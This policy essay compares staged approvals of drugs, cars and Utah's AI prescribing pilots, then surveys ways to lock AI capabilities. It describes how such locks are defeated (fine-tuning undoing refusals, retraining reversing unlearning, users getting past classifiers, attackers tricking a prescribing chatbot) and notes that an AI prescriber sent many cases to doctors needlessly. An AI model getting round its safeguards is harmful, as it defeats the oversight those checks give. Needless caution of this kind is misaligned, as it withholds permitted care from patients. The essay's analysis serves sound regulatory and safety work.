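Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial in which fewer women on the drug delivered before 37 weeks. The trial had not shown that fewer babies died or fell ill, and it was not designed to test this. The FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies and required a larger trial to check.

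That trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) reports that Makena made no statistically significant difference to the babies' health. It didn't reduce early births either, so the trial failed to reproduce the effect that had won the drug its approval.

In October 2020, almost ten years after Makena's approval, the FDA's drug center proposed to withdraw it. Nine days later, the company asked for a hearing. The agency granted the request in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022, after a year of disputes over documents and procedure. Meanwhile, Covis Pharma bought the original maker, and Makena stayed on the market.

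Covis accepted that the trial had not confirmed any benefit to babies but argued that the trial had studied the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States, and they had a lower risk of early birth than the women in the first trial. The objection was serious because a drug can work for high-risk patients and do nothing for others. The FDA's drug center tested it by looking for an effect in the higher-risk groups within the larger trial, and found none.

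Covis also offered new analyses of the old data. One measured the time from joining the trial to delivery, capped at 35 weeks, in a subset of 294 women. The trial's designers had not chosen this outcome, and it counted a stillbirth or miscarriage the same as a live birth. When the drug center ran one of the company's analyses on a similar group from the first trial, it did not find the apparent benefit.

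The advisory committee voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies. It voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena prevented early births. The committee also voted 14–1 to recommend taking the drug off the market, RAPS reported. The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena and its generics in April 2023, twelve years after approving the drug and two and a half years after proposing the withdrawal. By then, according to Fortune (2023), Covis had repeatedly tried to keep selling the drug while it ran further studies.

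The decision whether to withdraw Makena was harder because it was the only approved drug for its purpose, and some patients and doctors asked the agency to keep it available. If a regulator allows a product and the later evidence is bad, it has to take the product away from people who already use it, which is politically much harder than never allowing it.

### What patients gained from early access

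The pathway began with HIV, at a time when people with AIDS could not wait years for a survival trial. HIV had an unusually good surrogate, the amount of virus in a patient's blood. Because the virus causes the disease, a drug that kept that amount low was very likely to help. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* found that HIV drugs got through the process notably faster than drugs for other diseases. Accelerated approval also gave patients earlier access to imatinib, a drug that greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukemia.

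Naci and colleagues estimated the total benefit for Americans in the Medicare program, most of whom are 65 or older. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients received the drugs during the early access period and gained roughly 76,000 years of life in total, an average of about five months each.

Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the years of life gained. Forty-one gave patients no extra life, and four seem to have shortened it. About 17% of the patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and by 2020 the share had risen to 26%. The early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value.

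Part of the reason is that ineffective drugs stay in the early stage longer than effective ones. Among breast cancer drugs, uses with a survival benefit spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval, compared with 36 months for uses without one. More patients therefore took the drugs that didn't help. When the researchers capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to about $179,000 per year of life.

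These estimates come from a model that applies trial results to older patients in ordinary care and counts no benefit where survival data were missing. They compare early access with waiting until the date each confirmatory trial actually finished. Companies would probably have finished their trials sooner if they had not been allowed to sell early, so early access probably added fewer years of life than estimated. Even so, withholding every drug until its benefit was confirmed would have lost patients many thousands of years of life, mostly because of a few excellent drugs that nobody could identify with certainty beforehand.

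### The American reform of 2022

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory studies. The agency must now set the conditions of the study, which can include a target completion date, by the day it approves the drug. It can require the company to have the study underway before approval. Companies must report on progress every six months, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug whose study fails.

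The law gives the FDA a lot of discretion. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* points out that the FDA may decide that a drug needs no confirmatory study, as long as it publishes its reasons. The article raises the concern that writing this flexibility into law makes skipping the study look more legitimate.

The FDA has used its new powers. In early 2024 it withdrew Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, under the amended procedure. That March it rejected two applications from Regeneron because the confirmatory trials had not made enough progress, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that of the 11 new drugs and vaccines that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had their confirmatory studies underway or complete at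 the time.

It is too early to say how much the law has improved the evidence itself. A study that starts on time can still finish late or rely on a weak surrogate. Withdrawals were already speeding up before the law. HHS OIG found that half of all withdrawals since 1992 had come after January 2021, and Liu and colleagues found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over a study period that began in 2013. The FDA could evidently push companies harder under the old law once it decided to.

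The USC Schaeffer Center (2025), which supports the pathway, wants greater use of data from ordinary medical practice to help finish confirmatory studies on time. This would make it easier to collect evidence about patients who already take the drug. But these patients differ in many ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups provides much weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

### When Japanese approvals run out

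HeartSheet shows how an expiry date works in practice. The Japanese company Terumo grew muscle cells from a patient's thigh into thin sheets, which surgeons placed on the patient's failing heart. The health ministry approved the treatment in September 2015 for five years. Terumo had to track every patient who received it and compare them with heart patients who didn't.

Finding hospitals and patients took longer than Terumo expected, and in January 2019 the ministry extended the term to eight years. The company applied for full approval in September 2023, the month the extended term was due to end. Its main analysis covered 49 patients with transplanted sheets. For nine others, the cells had not grown well enough to use. In July 2024 the ministry's advisers concluded that the data did not show that the product worked, and recommended that the ministry refuse approval (Ministry of Health,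 Labour and Welfare, *Report on the Deliberation Results*, 2024). Terumo announced that it would end sales.

The process was slow. HeartSheet had its permission for almost nine years, and the regulator extended the deadline when Terumo was going to miss it. But Terumo had to apply again and justify keeping its permission, and the review took ten months from application to refusal. With Makena, the FDA had to justify withdrawing the drug, which took 30 months from proposal to decision. Terumo also had nothing to gain from leaving its study unfinished, unless it could count on further extensions.

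A second Japanese product came off the market in the same summer. AnGes stopped selling its gene therapy Collategene in June 2024 and planned to submit a new application, according to Pharma Japan. The ministry had approved only four products under the scheme as of March 2024, so the two withdrawals are a large share of a very small sample. Companies have continued to use the scheme despite its deadlines. In 2026 Japan conditionally approved two treatments made from reprogrammed stem cells, one of them for Parkinson's disease, The Medicine Maker reports.

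Japan has also begun to make the conditional period less profitable. In November 2025 the council that advises the ministry on medical prices backed halving a profit allowance in the price of conditionally approved regenerative products. A company that earns less before proving its product works has more reason to get the proof.

### How the default rule changes the incentive

A simple calculation explains why the default rule matters so much. Let *V* be what continued permission is worth to a company, *p* the chance that the confirmatory study gives a good result, and *c* the cost of the study. Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 10. (The units could be millions of dollars.)

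If permission continues by default, a company that never finishes its study keeps the 100. A company that finishes it pays 10 and has a 30% chance of losing the 100. Finishing therefore lowers its expected payoff by *c* + (1 − *p*)*V*, which is 10 + 30 = 40. The company does better to stall, even though its product probably works.

If the product stays locked until the study succeeds, a company that skips the study earns nothing. Finishing the study changes its payoff by *pV* − *c* = 70 − 10 = +60. Only the default rule differs between the two cases, since the study and the product are the same.

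An expiry date gives the same +60, as long as *V* counts only the sales after that date. The company keeps its earlier sales whether or not it does the study, so they don't affect the choice. This makes expiry attractive, because patients get the product early and the company still has a reason to finish. But the company has to believe in the date. Let *q* be the chance that it loses permission if it doesn't finish. The change in its payoff is then *qV* − (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*:

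| Chance of losing permission without a finished study | Change in payoff from finishing it |
|---|---|
| 0% (permission always continues) | −40 |
| 20% | −20 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 70% | +30 |
| 100% (permission always expires) | +60 |

On these numbers, the regulator needs to enforce its deadline at least 40% of the time. The less confident a company is in its product, the more it gains from delay and the stronger the threat has to be. These are also the products that most need testing. With a 20% chance of a good result, the company would stall unless it saw at least a 90% chance of losing permission.

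The regulator's response to failed studies also affects whether companies finish them. In the 2021 study by Gyawali and colleagues, about a third of the uses stayed approved after a bad result. If a company loses its permission after only two-thirds of failures, finishing the study under the American default lowers its payoff by 30 instead of 40. Leniency toward failure makes companies slightly more willing to finish, but it makes the results less useful. Companies have the least incentive to finish when the regulator reliably punishes failure and ignores delay.

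Most American companies finish their studies, although the model, taken literally, implies that they would hardly ever finish one they could avoid. The model omits the reward for success. Liu and colleagues found that in 30 of 48 conversions, the approved use differed from the original, such as treating patients at an earlier stage of the disease, which can mean many more customers. If a good result added 60 to the value of the permission, finishing would raise the payoff by 2, even with no threat of losing anything. Companies also need the FDA's goodwill for their next drug, as Carpenter and Ezell argue, and some want to know whether their product works.

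The model also leaves out timing. If a company's permission lasts five years and its study takes two, it has little reason to start in the first year when a bad result would end its sales early. Terumo applied in the last month of its extended term, which fits this pattern, although slow recruitment explains at least part of the delay. A regulator can set earlier deadlines for starting the study and enrolling patients, as the American reform does.

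The model's omission of selective reporting is more serious, because it treats *p* as a fact about the product when the company can influence it. A company can choose an easy measurement, search the data for a group of patients who seem to have benefited, or publish only its good results. The HHS inspector general found something like this even before approval. In a 2025 review of 24 accelerated approvals, the office had concerns about three, and for two of them the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan.

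Keeping a capability locked until it passes a test strengthens the temptation to keep testing until it does, because the developer can't earn anything from it before then. Suppose a useless product has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a test costs 1 and a pass is worth 100, each attempt has an expected profit of 4, and a company that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one pass. Drug companies can rarely afford 20 large trials, but an AI developer may be able to rerun its tests overnight. A staged license for AI would therefore have to require the developer to register each test in advance and report every result, including failures.

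AI models also have much shorter commercial lives than drugs. If a study takes a year and customers will have moved to a newer model by then, *V* might be 10 instead of 100. With the same cost and chance of success, the payoff from finishing the study is 7 − 10 = −3, so the developer won't finish it even if the capability stays locked. A regulator could ask for shorter studies, or let a developer use evidence from one model to support its successor. For the second option, the regulator would need good reason to think the two models behave alike, since the old model's results would be a surrogate for the new one's.

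## What regulators have learned from AI systems already deployed in stages

A few AI systems already operate under rules that loosen in steps, so readers can look up what evidence the regulator had at each step. Utah applies such rules to software that prescribes medicine and California to driverless cars. An international rule on cars that keep their own lane began with a low speed limit, which governments later raised.

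### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions for people in Utah. State law reserves that task for licensed professionals, so the company needed an exemption. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract. Both sides signed the contract in October 2025, although it is still published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

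A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If nothing looks wrong, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

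The contract lists 192 drugs that the system may renew. Many are mild, such as vitamins and laxatives, but the list also includes antidepressants, birth control, heart drugs and five drugs that prevent blood clots.

Human review loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system issues renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterward. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

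Some published accounts of these terms differ from the contract. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, writes that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the contract sets the number at 250 patients in total. The contract lists nine drug classes, so the law firm's version would require at least 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in phase two. Under the contract, doctors must review all decisions in that phase, and sampling starts only in phase three.

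The contract is vague about when the system can move to the next phase. For example, Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but the contract doesn't set a passing level. Read literally, it allows the system to advance once enough patients have used it. State officials have since said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins, which leaves them to decide how much safety is enough.

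Utah's AI system for renewing prescriptions went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January. An Associated Press story in ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), reported that in July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. The contract's 12-month term began at signing, so most of it had passed before the AI could renew a prescription without a doctor. The term ended in October 2026, and the contract allows one extension of up to a year.

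### What the first months measured

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Of the cases the AI sent to a doctor, they thought 69% needed one and the AI had been overly cautious in the other 31%.

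At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 180 of 250 requests, and doctors would accept about 164 of those recommendations and question 16. The AI would send the other 70 requests to a doctor, about 22 of them unnecessarily.

The state also reported a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor approved. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. This method could only raise the figure, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, where another review might have found mistakes.

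The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, which gives the company influence over the evidence used to decide its future. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. In *Healthcare AI*, slides prepared for the medical board, Utah officials add that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair standard because doctors often disagree about the same patient.

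But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not know about it either, and both would approve the renewal. Agreement with doctors is therefore a surrogate for patient outcomes, like tumor shrinkage in a cancer trial. The state would have to follow patients to learn whether the renewals were good for them.

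After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because officials had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The absence of incidents is weak evidence of the AI's safety, since a doctor reviewed every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy. The cases in which doctor and AI disagreed are more informative. Doctronic graded how much harm each disagreement could have caused, and none that it reported was above "minor-to-moderate risk."

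### The medical board objects

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the immediate suspension of the AI refill pilot, which the board had learned of only after the system was live. In its letter, the board argues that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. The Associated Press reported that the five people who oversee the program are AI specialists and that none is a doctor.

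The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. These are good reasons not to stop phase one, but they don't address the board's worry about the later phases, when patients will get their drugs before any doctor has looked at the case.

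The criticism led to changes. In a May 6 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients on three of the clot-preventing drugs would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice."

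The hardest question in the memo was whether to require a patient's full health record. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys have begun to fail. Officials conceded that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Still, they only encouraged patients to share their records. Requiring the records would have shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

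Officials later told the board that they had removed one drug, clarified liability and improved the requirements for records. Fierce Healthcare's count of 191 drugs is consistent with that removal.

None of these changes depended on data from the pilot. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had read the drug list and recognized the risky entries, which they could have done before launch. Utah now has a joint working group with the medical board and has asked for its help with about 40 new proposals.

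### Acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system start a treatment. Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and other topical acne drugs to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app does not offer oral drugs or treat severe acne, and it can choose only from its original list of treatments.

In Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. This stage covers 500 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but ends with the 500th patient overall according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

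Nolla's stages are shorter than Doctronic's, which makes sense if Nolla's mistakes are likely to cause less serious harm, such as a rash rather than a stroke. The main evidence before Nolla's launch was the company's own figure that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

Utah seems to have learned from the earlier pilot. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) starts Nolla's 12-month trial when customers can use the product, so a slow launch doesn't shorten the trial. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October program included outside evaluators from the beginning. Utah has also authorized Legion Health to renew prescriptions for mental health drugs. According to the Utah Department of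 Commerce, that pilot starts with a review of 250 requests, whereas Doctronic's counts patients instead of requests.

All of these pilots share a legal weakness because Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for FDA permission.

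### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved quickly through California's permit stages. In September 2021 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles let it deploy driverless cars on some San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and only in decent weather. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let it charge fares under similar limits. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo sell rides across the city at any hour.

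The evidence behind these steps was thin. The DMV's rules required a company to summarize its testing and certify that its cars were safe in the conditions it had chosen, but set no minimum number of miles. San Francisco's fire department had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted for the expansion, said that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in their potential to make roads safer. The limits on Cruise also kept its cars to the hours when streets are emptiest, so a good record was weak evidence of how they would cope with daytime crowds.

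A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Then, on October 2, a human driver hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then directed it to pull over, and the car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had depended on Cruise to tell it what happened when one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. According to the agency, Cruise did not show it the dragging when the two first met. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a bad connection and had not mentioned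 the dragging aloud.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, while the FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena after proposing to do so. The DMV could act before hearing the company's objections. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so it moved back a stage and could still earn back the suspended permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

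California still uses the three DMV permits. A revision the DMV proposed in April 2025 requires at least 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car, or 500,000 for a heavy truck, before the maker can apply for the next permit. It also lets the agency limit a fleet's size, speed or area without suspending the whole permit. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

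### Lane keeping at 60 and 130 km/h

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The driver must be ready to take over when the car signals. Governments adopted the rule in June 2020 with a limit of 60 km/h, which in practice restricted the system to traffic jams. Two years later they agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023 and to allow automatic lane changes.

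In June 2022, UN regulators voted to raise the maximum speed for automated lane-keeping systems under Regulation No. 157 from 60 to 130 km/h. Experience at 60 km/h can't have been the main reason for the change, even though it looks like a staged license, because few cars had such systems. Mercedes-Benz had begun selling the first system approved under the rule only a month before the vote, in Germany, and Honda had leased about 100 cars with a similar system in Japan.

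Even a long record in traffic jams would have been little help in judging whether a system was safe at higher speeds. The original rule required a car to detect obstacles at least 46 meters ahead. Braking at 6 meters per second squared, a car needs about 23 meters to stop from 60 km/h and about 109 meters from 130 km/h. A system with a perfect record at 60 km/h could therefore be unable to detect an obstacle in time to stop from 130 km/h.

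Regulators relied on engineering evidence. Before a car model with automated driving can go on sale, an approval authority audits its design and tests it on a track and on the road. Among other things, when another vehicle cuts in, the car has to avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. Raising the general speed limit for automated driving did not by itself allow any car to drive itself faster, because each maker still had to get approval for its own system at its own speed. Mercedes-Benz got approval for 95 km/h in Germany only at the end of 2024.

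Track tests are a sensible basis for allowing higher speeds, since engineers know that cut-ins and sudden stops are dangerous and can stage them hundreds of times. They are a weaker basis when nobody knows which situations to stage. The Cruise accident, for example, involved a second vehicle, a person under the car and a maneuver that would usually have been the safe choice.

### How much a clean stage can show

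If serious events occur at a true rate of *p* per case and cases are independent, the chance that a system handles *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still plausible after such a run is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on *p*.

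| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the rate | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| 250 (Doctronic's phase one) | 1.2% | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's phases one and two) | 0.24% | 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

If Doctronic completes both of its closely reviewed phases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 417 renewals. At a million renewals a year, that would be about 2,400 serious errors annually. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot couldn't show that.

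Phase three would add evidence slowly because doctors review only 5–10% of renewals. Showing that the serious error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviewed cases with no serious errors, or about 47,000 with one. The system would have to issue 300,000 to 600,000 renewals to produce 30,000 reviewed cases.

The figures are worse for any one drug. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, there are on average 1.3 patients per drug. If requests were spread evenly, about seven patients would be taking one of the five clot-preventing drugs. Seven cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. A regulator who wants to know the error rate for the dangerous drugs has to count them separately, as would have happened under the law firm's mistaken version of the contract.

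Driverless cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. Americans have about one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles they drive, but 50,000 miles without a crash can only show that a driverless car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers are involved in roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death.

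Regulators can learn faster by counting milder events, which happen more often. Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. That was too few to compare deaths, but enough for its researchers to report far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same kinds of roads. In Utah, the graded disagreements between doctors and the AI could serve the same purpose. The method works only if the mild events have the same causes as the severe ones. For example, a car that rarely has minor collisions may still respond wrongly when a person is underneath it.

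### Harms that escape the count

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. This is doubtful even for ordinary patients. Utah's AI office admits in its May memo that nobody knows how the people who choose to use Doctronic differ from everyone else. Early users may be young and comfortable with computers, while later users may be older, have more illnesses and take more drugs that can interact.

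The assumption fails for people who set out to cause harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 tries to trick the system into issuing a drug they shouldn't have. The chance that any of the first 1,250 patients tries this is about 1.2%, so the system could finish both phases with a perfect record even if the trick worked every time. Once someone finds a trick that works, they can also post it online, so the rate of attempts in the pilot doesn't predict the rate a year later.

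Regulators can learn about such weaknesses only by having people look for them. Utah now requires applicants to give the state a version of the product that officials can attack themselves, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops are the more convincing part of that answer because they work whatever the user types, while the claim about typical users doesn't cover attackers.

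Deliberate misuse is a large part of the worry with general-purpose models. If nobody uses a new model for a serious cyberattack for a year, its safeguards might be working, or no capable attacker might have tried yet. A regulator can't tell which from the number of attacks alone.

### When the model changes

The results of a stage apply only to the version tested in it. After the findings about excess caution, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state is in no hurry for this change and describes overcaution in its data sheet as welcome in a new system.

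Much of the existing evidence might not apply if the AI were allowed to handle more renewals itself. All the extra renewals would come from the 28% of cases that it now sends to a doctor, and doctors thought that 69% of those cases did need one. The 91% agreement rate comes from the easier cases, so it doesn't predict how well the AI would do on the harder ones.

Doctronic's contract does not require a new review when the model changes. The state must approve changes to the written protocol, but that protocol already provides for "continuous improvement" and allows clinical outcomes to be used in training the AI. Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, warned in a commentary quoted by TechTarget that vendors may be able to make significant changes to a system already in use with less scrutiny than it received initially.

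Frequent updates make it hard to collect enough evidence about any version. Suppose a system is used on 100 patients a month, is updated monthly, and makes no serious errors in a year. If all the versions were the same, the 1,200 cases would put the upper bound on the serious error rate at 0.25%. If each version is judged only on its own 100 cases, the bound is 3%. The appropriate bound is somewhere in between, depending on how much each update changed the system.

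A license therefore needs to define a material change, meaning one that requires more evidence about the system. Counting every change as material would discourage companies from fixing faults, so it would be better to base the definition on what a change does. Doctronic already has to log every decision, so it could run each new version on the old cases. If the new version decided differently in 5 of 1,250 cases, doctors could read all five, and the old record would still describe the system fairly. The state should treat a version that decided 200 of them differently as a new product.

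Rerunning old cases can miss faults in a new version, because what a patient reveals depends on what the chatbot asks. If the new version stopped asking about recent laboratory tests, the old transcripts would still contain the answers, so the test would not detect the omission. The license should therefore name some changes that always count as material, such as a new underlying model, additional drugs, or a higher threshold for calling a doctor. Changes that only make the system more careful, such as dropping flecainide, could take effect immediately.

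Other regulators already use parts of this approach. Under UN Regulation No. 156, carmakers must track the software versions relevant to a car's approval and check whether an update affects that approval. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices file a plan that describes future changes and the tests each change must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

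Progress in AI adds to the pressure to update. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. At that pace, the best models would advance this much during a stage:

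| Length of the stage | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 7 months (Doctronic's phase one, at least) | 3.8 times |
| 12 months (the term of both contracts) | 10 times |
| 24 months (Doctronic's term with an extension) | 100 times |

METR measures mostly software tasks, so the table doesn't mean that an AI doctor becomes ten times better in a year. A model already in use stays the same until the company replaces it, but by the end of a 12-month stage the company will probably want a much stronger one, about which the stage has provided little evidence. People trying to get around a safeguard will also have stronger tools than the testers had when they first checked it.

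Shorter stages would help, and a popular general-purpose model could supply the cases quickly, since a chatbot with millions of users has 30,000 conversations in far less than a day. But finding out whether any of those conversations did harm can't be hurried. A patient whose kidneys slowly fail on a renewed drug may notice nothing for months, which is why Utah requests a doctor's visit around day 90 in its memo. A stage has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, which for some harms will be longer than the model stays on the market.

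## Can one capability be locked while the rest of a model stays available?

Utah can stop Doctronic's software from renewing prescriptions for a heart drug by taking the drug off the list of those it may renew. A general-purpose model has no such list, and it uses the same weights to write payroll code, explain photosynthesis and find flaws in a bank's servers. To lock one of these abilities, a developer has to change the model itself or put controls around it.

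### Locks inside the model

The most thorough way to lock a capability is to filter documents on the dangerous topic out of the training data, because a model can't reproduce information it was never trained on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests. They also held up well against later attempts to train them on the subject, through as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words). But they could still use the missing material when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

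Results vary between experiments. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2025, filtering text about weapons of mass destruction out of the training data reduced the model's advantage over guessing on questions about those weapons by only about a third. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more knowledge of related subjects. Their largest filtered model did only as well at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, though even the largest was far smaller than a frontier model.

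Filtering is awkward for a staged license because nobody can unlock the capability later without retraining. If the evidence for unlocking it arrives in a year, the developer has to train the model again on the missing text. Filtering therefore better suits capabilities that a regulator never expects to unlock for anyone.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. It costs far less than retraining, but the usual methods mostly hide the knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo the effects of leading methods.

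Two newer methods last longer. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes one, which suppresses the knowledge in a model and then trains a partly scrambled copy to imitate it. The copy learns the suppressed model's behavior without the hidden knowledge. It resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computing power, a modest saving.

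In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steer what a model learns about biology into a reserved set of weights during training, then delete those weights. On a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older unlearning method. This looks like the best match for a staged license, because a developer could keep the deleted weights and put them back for vetted users. However, Wikipedia is very different from the data used to train frontier models.

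The most common way to lock a capability is to train the model to refuse requests for it, which leaves the capability in place. This takes few resources, and the model can make fine distinctions because it can use the whole conversation. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites studies showing that such training is shallow. In one, about a hundred examples were enough to undo it, and in another, further training on harmless data weakened it. A hospital that further trains a licensed model on its own records could therefore weaken a lock by accident.

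### Locks around the model

A narrow safety classifier adds a modest amount of computing and refuses few ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that its classifiers used 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. A successor that Anthropic published in January 2026 refused 0.05%. These burdens grow when a classifier has to cover a whole field of knowledge instead of a short list of weapons questions. Skilled users can sometimes get past classifiers, as they can with every lock described here.

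Limits on tools and permissions, such as withholding a password, are probably the most dependable lock, because they hold no matter what a user types. But they cover only the model's actions, so a model with no tools can still explain how to do something, and the user can then carry out the steps.

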